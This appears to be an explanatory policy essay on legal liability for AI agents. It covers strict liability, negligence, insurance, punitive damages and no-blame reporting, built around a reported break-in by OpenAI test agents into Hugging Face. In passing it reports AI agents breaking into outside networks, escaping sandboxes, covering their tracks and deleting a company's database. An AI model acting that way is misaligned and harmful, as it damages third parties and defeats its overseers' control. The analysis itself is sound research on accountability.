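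Open models are the hardest case for strict liability because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how people use it or correct a dangerous fault in every copy. Strict liability might end open publication of the most capable models, which Hugging Face would regret, since it used an open model to investigate the attack. But a developer that cannot recall its model has more reason to test it before publishing.

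Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. Under the Rhode Island bill, Meta would probably not be liable, because the terrorists would have intended the harm. The bill would also treat anyone who fine-tunes a model (adjusts it with further training) as a developer, so a small business that adapted an open model could face strict liability. The New York bill avoids this with its $100 million threshold.

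### Sharing and insuring the cost

If a user orders an agent to break in, the user is the obvious person to sue, but Weil and colleagues point out that some users, such as terrorists, will never pay. Existing law on dangerous activities does not fully settle whether the developer should then pay. It holds a defendant liable even when a third party's carelessness or recklessness contributed to the harm, but the Restatement (Second) takes no position on deliberate acts by third parties, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016).

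Several businesses may also have contributed to harm that no one intended. Suppose an agent does $1 million of damage, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the model's developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the company that supplied a tool. If each owes only its own share and the tool company is bankrupt, the victim loses $200,000. If each is liable for the whole amount, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the others.

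Britain has a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which an insurer pays the victim promptly and then claims against whoever was responsible. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, recommends this as a model for AI agents. It also proposes shifting responsibility from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share.

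Contracts could undo some of this. A developer with a strong bargaining position can require its customers to cover its losses, as IMDA's group warned. The victim would still be paid, but a small business might have to pay for a fault in a model it could neither inspect nor change.

Insurers would find these risks difficult to price. They usually rely on accidents being fairly independent, as most house fires are. But thousands of businesses may run agents on the same model, and a single fault could affect all of them at once. Weil and colleagues warn that losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

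Weil would nevertheless require developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless it bought cover or showed that it had enough money of its own. Insurers would then have a large say in which models reach the public, and might refuse to cover a safe one because they had no data about it.

He rejects the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance but limits their liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

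Insurers in California cannot cover punitive damages, so the insurance he wants developers to buy could not pay the damages he wants courts to impose for near misses. They also cannot cover losses that the insured company caused wilfully. A developer's lack of intent may therefore determine whether its insurer pays, even if it is no defence against the victim's claim.

A compensation fund could pay victims without a lawsuit. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares such funds with ordinary liability and with immunity for developers that accept audits and publish information about their systems. A fund would suit small losses that nobody would go to court over, such as a lost place in a fitness class. But developers with worse accident records would have to contribute more, or careful companies would pay for careless ones.

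## Whether "no malice" weakens the incentive to prevent harm

A developer decides how carefully to test an AI agent before anybody knows whether the agent will do damage. The company's explanation after an accident cannot change that decision, but it can affect how carefully the next company tests. If "nobody meant any harm" reliably reduced what a company had to pay, other developers would notice and have less reason to spend money on precautions.

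### Shavell's model

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains how liability rules affect spending on precautions. Call the cost of precautions *x*, the chance of an accident after spending that much *p*(*x*), and the loss *h*. Society as a whole does best when this total is as low as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The developer has a different total in mind, because it counts only what it expects to pay itself:

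*x* + expected liability

Suppose a developer is planning a hacking test, and a break-in would cost other people $100 million. The developer can choose among three levels of precaution.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Basic | $1 million | 4% | $4 million | $5 million |
| Full | $3 million | 1% | $1 million | $4 million |

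Full precautions are best for society, although they leave a 1% chance of a break-in. Moving from basic to full precautions costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected loss, so a court using the Hand formula would find it negligent to stop at basic precautions.

What the developer does depends on when it has to pay. The next table shows its own expected costs, in millions of dollars.

| When the developer pays for a break-in | None | Basic | Full | Its cheapest choice |
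|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it meant to cause harm | 0 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Always (strict liability) | 10 | 5 | 4 | Full |
| Only if it took less than full precautions (negligence) | 10 | 5 | 3 | Full |

Under the first rule, a developer that means no harm never pays for the harm it causes, so precautions only cost it money and it has a financial reason to skip them. This is the main economic objection to excusing a company from paying because it lacked malice.

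Strict liability and negligence lead to the same precautions here, but under negligence a court must also decide which precautions were worth taking and whether the developer took them. Shavell explains that if courts often get this wrong, people tend to spend too much on precautions, because they are trying to avoid being wrongly found negligent as well as to prevent accidents.

Some precautions are also hard for a court to observe. Shavell mentions how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how attentively an engineer reads an agent's logs. A negligence rule does little to encourage care that nobody can check afterwards. Strict liability encourages it because the developer pays for the accident whether or not it was careful.

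The model assumes that a developer knows the odds of harm and wants to keep its costs down. Nobody knows those odds for AI agents, and a company may care more about releasing its product before competitors do. Shavell describes his survey as mainly theoretical. Some of the best evidence on whether liability changes behaviour comes from driving, and it is mixed. Several American states have no-fault car insurance, which limits an injured person's right to sue a careless driver. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) found more fatal accidents in those states, but Loughran's RAND study of the same year, *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents in the United States*, found no clear difference. The theory may fit companies better than drivers, because companies employ lawyers to estimate what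 they might owe and few drivers do.

### Untraced harm and limited assets

Strict liability gives the right incentive only if the developer expects to pay for the whole loss. Two common problems reduce how much the developer expects to pay, and in the invented example either one alone leads it to take only basic precautions.

| Under strict liability | None | Basic | Full | Its cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
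| Victims trace every break-in, and the developer can pay | 10 | 5 | 4 | Full |
| Victims trace only half of break-ins to the developer | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | Basic |
| The developer can pay only $25 million | 2.5 | 2 | 3.25 | Basic |

AI agents are hard to trace. Neither Hugging Face nor Australia's government knew whose agents had broken in until OpenAI told them. Developers usually control the logs, so they could make their agents harder to trace by recording less. Yao argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. That is a reason for courts to hold gaps in the logs against the company, as English judges may already do.

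A victim who identifies the right company can still recover nothing. Haykel points out that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who was even 1% at fault for her own loss generally can't recover in negligence. A user who left her payment details where an agent could reach them might lose her claim under this rule. The developer would then pay her nothing, just as if the accident had never been traced to it.

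*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the other difficulty, that some people and companies cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. A company with $25 million has nothing more to lose once the damage passes $25 million. This would hardly matter for a large developer facing losses like Hugging Face's, but it would for a start-up, or for anyone whose agent might shut down a power grid. A rich developer could also deliberately limit what it stands to lose by running its riskiest tests through a small subsidiary.

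Negligence preserves the incentive slightly better here. Suppose the developer can pay at most $60 million in damages. Under strict liability, basic precautions cost it $3.4 million, including expected damages, and full precautions cost $3.6 million, so it chooses basic precautions. Under negligence, a developer that takes full precautions owes no damages. Full precautions then cost it only $3 million, so it takes them. If it could pay only $25 million, it would choose basic precautions under both rules.

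One remedy is to make someone with more money pay as well. If a parent company controls its subsidiary's tests, making the parent liable gives it a reason to insist on precautions. Another is to charge the developer for the risk in advance. A company with $25 million could not pay for the damage from a $100 million break-in, but it could pay a $10 million charge for running the test with no precautions, or $1 million with full ones. Regulators would have to estimate the risk to set the charge, which is difficult.

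Shavell also suggests criminal penalties, since fear of prison may deter people who have no money to lose. But hacking crimes require intent. Someone who carelessly runs dangerous agents through a company with no assets can therefore expect neither to pay much in damages nor to be convicted, and the lack of malice protects that person almost completely.

Dividing responsibility among several companies can also weaken incentives. If a strict rule splits the $100 million equally between a developer and a deployer, each expects to pay $50 million, and the developer again stops at basic precautions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole chain of companies behind an agent. If a rule leaves any of them with nothing to lose, that company has an incentive to spend too little on preventing harm. The paper says that under current rules, the employee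 who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the mistake is not.

### Whether to run the test at all

So far the developer has been choosing only how carefully to run its test. It also chooses whether to run the test and how many times.

Suppose the test is worth $3.5 million to the developer. With full precautions, it costs society $4 million ($3 million for the precautions and $1 million in remaining expected loss), so it would be better not to run it. Under negligence, the developer spends $3 million on precautions and owes nothing if the agents escape anyway, so it runs the test and gains $500,000. Under strict liability, it expects to spend $4 million, so it cancels the test. If it had to pay only for intended harm, it would run the test without precautions and leave other people with $10 million of expected losses.

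Shavell explains that this happens because courts usually judge how carefully someone acted and rarely whether they acted too often. A developer that runs the test ten times with full precautions has almost a 10% chance of causing at least one break-in, about the same chance as if it ran the test once with none. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for any break-in during those ten runs.

The case for strict liability is weaker if the test benefits other people. If the results would give outside companies $2 million worth of help in protecting themselves, the test is worth $5.5 million to society and should go ahead. Strict liability would still stop it, because the developer counts only its own $3.5 million benefit. A subsidy of more than $500,000 would fix this. OpenAI's argument that hacking tests help developers design safeguards is therefore a decent argument for public funding, but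 a weaker one for excusing developers from paying when the tests go wrong.

### Punitive damages

In most civil claims for accidental harm, malice affects how much the defendant pays only through punitive damages. California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows these damages, except for breach of contract, if the victim proves "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

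The statute defines malice as either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury or "despicable conduct" with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. A company that truthfully says it did not intend to hurt anyone has ruled out only the first kind, because it could still have known the danger and gone ahead.

Companies have a further protection against punitive damages when the wrongdoer was an employee. The victim must show that an officer, director or managing agent was involved, for example by approving the conduct or knowingly keeping on an unfit employee. An engineer's conscious disregard is not enough on its own. If OpenAI's leaders did not understand the early warnings in July, as the company says, that could be a good defence. Unfortunately, the rule gives more protection to companies whose leaders are slow to learn of problems.

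Many economists think malice is the wrong test. In their view, the reason to charge a company more than the harm it did is that it often gets away with paying nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. If *q* is the chance that a victim successfully makes the developer pay, the total award should be:

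*h* ÷ *q*

In the invented example, victims trace half of all break-ins, so the award should be $100 million ÷ 0.5, or $200 million, split equally between compensation and punitive damages. The developer now has a 50% chance of paying $200 million after a break-in, an expected cost of $100 million, so it goes back to full precautions.

Intent still has a minor role in this approach. People who do harm deliberately often hide it, so they are harder to catch. Shavell's example is a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that extra damages may be necessary to offset the satisfaction a spiteful person gets from hurting someone. Nobody suggests that anyone at OpenAI enjoyed the break-in, so only the chance of escaping liability would matter in that case.

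*Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) goes further and says courts must award these damages even against a defendant that did nothing outrageous, if it escaped liability before. Calandrillo also wants to abolish the US Supreme Court's rough limit of ten times compensation. The limit would matter for AI agents if victims traced only one break-in in 20, because the formula would then give punitive damages of 19 times compensation. Calandrillo discloses that he contributed to a brief supporting punitive damages against Exxon over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

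The multiplier has two weaknesses. It gives a developer that can pay only $25 million no more reason to prevent harm, since a bill for $200 million is no worse for it than a bill for $100 million. It could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents had broken in. If a court doubled the award because such break-ins are usually hard to trace, OpenAI would pay double for a break-in it had disclosed itself. But under the formula, a developer that reports every incident has no chance of escaping liability, so *q* is 1 and it should pay compensation only. One that stays silent until it is caught should pay the multiple.

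There is little evidence that punitive damages prevent accidents. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared American states that allow punitive damages with the few that generally do not, and found no sign that the damages made companies safer. The comparison is rough, because a company based in a state without punitive damages can still face them where its customers live. The awards also depended on how badly the company had behaved, so his result is weak evidence for or against the multiplier that Polinsky and Shavell recommend, which no state has adopted as its general rule.

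### Whether "no malice" works as an alibi

Developers who deny malice are usually talking about their software, and have rarely used the exact words "no malice" about themselves. OpenAI, for example, said that its models had no malicious intent. Such a claim is probably true but, taken literally, has no bearing on whether the company took a foolish risk. Critics worry that people will treat it as a defense of the company anyway.

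Two articles suggest, though they are too few to establish, that commentators treat a lack of malice as evidence of care. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Rich Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that "The model wasn't malicious." He also wrote that both companies had handled the response well and that his post was not about anyone being negligent. Five weeks later, OpenAI published the dates of its early alerts and of its decision to restart the tests. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that nobody had told the agents to attack, and he described the engineers as careful. Neither writer had any reason to protect OpenAI. Both had good support for saying that nobody intended harm, but not for inferring that people had been careful.

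Another complaint is that talk of malice hides the decisions people made. Brinsa argues that people build a system's autonomy. Someone selects the model, connects it to tools, gives it credentials and decides whether it needs approval before acting. After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, its written confession, which listed the principles it had violated, got attention. But the cloud platform had not required anyone to confirm the deletion.

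Brinsa criticizes the word "rogue", which sounds like the opposite of "no malice" but can have the same effect. Whether a company says that its model rebelled or that it meant well, the company draws attention to the model's motives and away from the people who gave it access.

The defenders reasonably answer that denying malice can turn attention straight back to design. After saying that the model wasn't malicious, Mogull discusses why the containment failed and who suffers when it does. He recommends tighter control of outgoing connections, separated networks, and monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, because each step may look harmless by itself. He calls the decision to switch off safeguards defensible but says that this "doesn't excuse the result". Tunguz likewise treats intent as an explanation of why the agents acted as they did and says that the useful question is control.

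The "no malice" explanation is better than treating the software as a villain. Engineers who blame the break-in on a malicious machine will look for malice in the next model and may feel safe when they find none. Mogull warns that the behaviour has nothing to do with malice and gets worse as models become more competent. A developer that took this warning seriously would spend more on containment.

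The phrase "no malice" can therefore draw attention away from a company's decisions or toward them, and what the company says next matters more than the phrase. A victim learns almost nothing from "The model meant no harm, and we are reviewing our processes." "Nobody told the agents to break in, but we switched off the filters, and we restarted the tests two days after finding a compromise" also denies malice, but it discloses the decisions. OpenAI eventually disclosed most of this. In its July post, the company admitted that the safeguards were off, which counts against the claim that such language always conceals the choice, but the restart only became public in August.

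The defenders' other argument is that companies will admit fewer accidents if doing so brings accusations of wickedness, a claim other industries have tested.

### No-blame reporting in aviation and medicine

American pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up with NASA in 1976, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. The FAA calls it voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. NASA collects the reports and removes the names, so pilots aren't confessing to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

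A pilot who reports can also avoid a penalty, but only if she meets the conditions listed in NASA (2021). Her violation must have been "inadvertent and not deliberate". It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that she was unqualified. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must have sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of the date she became aware, or should have become aware, of it.

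The word "inadvertent" matters most for reckless conduct, and an American appeal court interpreted it in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982). An airline captain bound for Sheridan, Wyoming, had landed a passenger jet by mistake at the much smaller airport in nearby Buffalo. The court denied him the protection because he had been reckless. It reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has spilled it inadvertently, but someone who balances the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if he hopes it will stay there, because he chose where to put it. In the same way, the protection covers a pilot who misreads an instrument but not one who chooses not to look at it.

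By that standard, it would not have been enough for OpenAI to say honestly, "We did not intend it." Although nobody there chose the break-in, people chose to run the test without filters and to restart it, and those choices look more like balancing the cup than knocking it over.

OpenAI would also have had trouble meeting the other conditions. It announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after making the connection, well within the ten-day limit. But the break-in did real damage to somebody else, which makes it closer to an accident than to the near misses the system is meant for. OpenAI waited 30 days after noticing the Medicare breach to disclose it.

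Protection of this kind increases reporting. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they admitted a mistake. Parliament then passed a law that protected those who reported promptly, except in cases of accidents or sabotage. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, counted 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Fear of punishment had clearly been keeping controllers from reporting. The figures don't show that flying became safer, which is much harder to measure because accidents are rare.

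In medicine, disclosure has worked alongside compensation. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering them money when the care had been poor. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman, Boothman et al., 2010) found that the rate of new lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. Still, the hospitals were not sued more often after they began admitting more mistakes.

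Apologies alone have done less well. Many American states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws did not generally reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who don't perform surgery faced more lawsuits afterwards. Perhaps some patients learned from the apology that there had been a mistake worth suing over. Michigan's patients got an explanation and an offer of money together. A developer that says it meant no harm and offers nothing more is closer to a doctor who only apologises.

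Leniency is riskier with AI developers than with pilots. A pilot is on the plane, so she has a strong reason to avoid a crash even if nobody will fine her. An AI developer runs its tests far from the people who will suffer if the agents escape. Aviation's scheme also protects individuals, who may fear for their jobs, whereas a developer is a company with a legal department. It makes sense to protect an engineer who reports a bad sandbox, but it doesn't follow that her employer should get the same protection.

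The aviation scheme also limits only what the regulator can do to the pilot, and leaves a passenger's right to compensation intact. Some proposals for AI would go further. Haykel describes California's SB 813, under which private bodies would audit developers and certify those that passed, giving them a defence if they were sued over injury or property damage. If the auditors insisted on full precautions, the bill would work much like negligence in the invented example. But the auditors would depend on developers for business, and Haykel fears that they would compete by being lax. An easy certificate would leave developers about as careless as a rule under which they paid only for intended harm.

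Developers already share some information about their agents' misbehaviour. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping from sandboxes or covering their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR non-public information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outside researchers investigate the worst ones by running the models, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Investigators could then find the cause without first deciding whom to blame. Their work would also make it much harder to call an incident unprecedented.

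That is why a company might prefer not to keep a list. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* notes that under negligence, a developer that studies its model's risks and then releases it anyway has created evidence against itself, while a developer that never studied them has not. Strict liability removes this problem because the developer owes the same amount whatever it knew, and knowing more can only help it avoid accidents. Shavell similarly argues that excusing people for accidents nobody could have foreseen gives them less reason to learn about the risks.

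### Damages, prosecution, reputation and regulation

Whether the phrase saves a company money depends on who is listening.

| Area | What a lack of malice changes | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Usually nothing | Clear law |
| Punitive damages | It answers half of California's definition of malice | Clear law; whether these awards make companies safer is in dispute |
| Prosecution | A lack of intent usually defeats a federal hacking charge | Clear law; its effect on developers' care is only argument |
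| Reputation | It may soften opinions of the engineers | Experiments with written stories |
| Regulation | It can reduce some European fines, but doesn't prevent an FTC case | Clear law; whether the phrase sways officials is unknown |

A denial of malice could still affect compensation indirectly if it persuaded juries to award less or victims to settle for less. In the invented example, a developer under strict liability that expected to pay 20% less in damages would still take full precautions, at an expected cost of $3.8 million against $4.2 million for basic ones. It would switch to basic precautions only if it expected a reduction of more than a third. Real developers have more than three options, so a smaller reduction might make them slightly less careful. Nobody has measured whether a denial of malice reduces awards against AI companies, or by how much.

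A press statement carries almost no weight in a prosecution, which depends on whether anyone intended the access. Because the law requires intent, carelessness seldom leads to a hacking conviction, so the threat of one gives developers little reason to be careful. Rewording the statement would not change that. The threat may do more to deter a manager who sees agents inside somebody else's network from letting them continue.

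Saying "no malice" is most likely to help a company's reputation, because customers and journalists don't have to follow a legal test. The experiments on blame suggest that good intentions help people more than they help machines, but none of them tested a company's statement after a break-in. Shavell's model also gives a reason to doubt that reputation can replace liability. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. But Hugging Face was not a customer in the hacking test. When the victims are strangers, customers may keep paying the same price, and the company loses business only if they fear being harmed next or are angry on the victims' behalf.

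Hearing that there was "no malice" has not stopped officials from acting. Congressman Ted Lieu accepted that OpenAI's model had no malice and still promoted his AI Kill Switch Act. The FTC opened its investigation, state attorneys general sued, and Australia set up an inquiry, all after OpenAI had explained that nobody directed the break-ins. Officials might have been harsher if the company had said less about its intentions, but there is no way to check.
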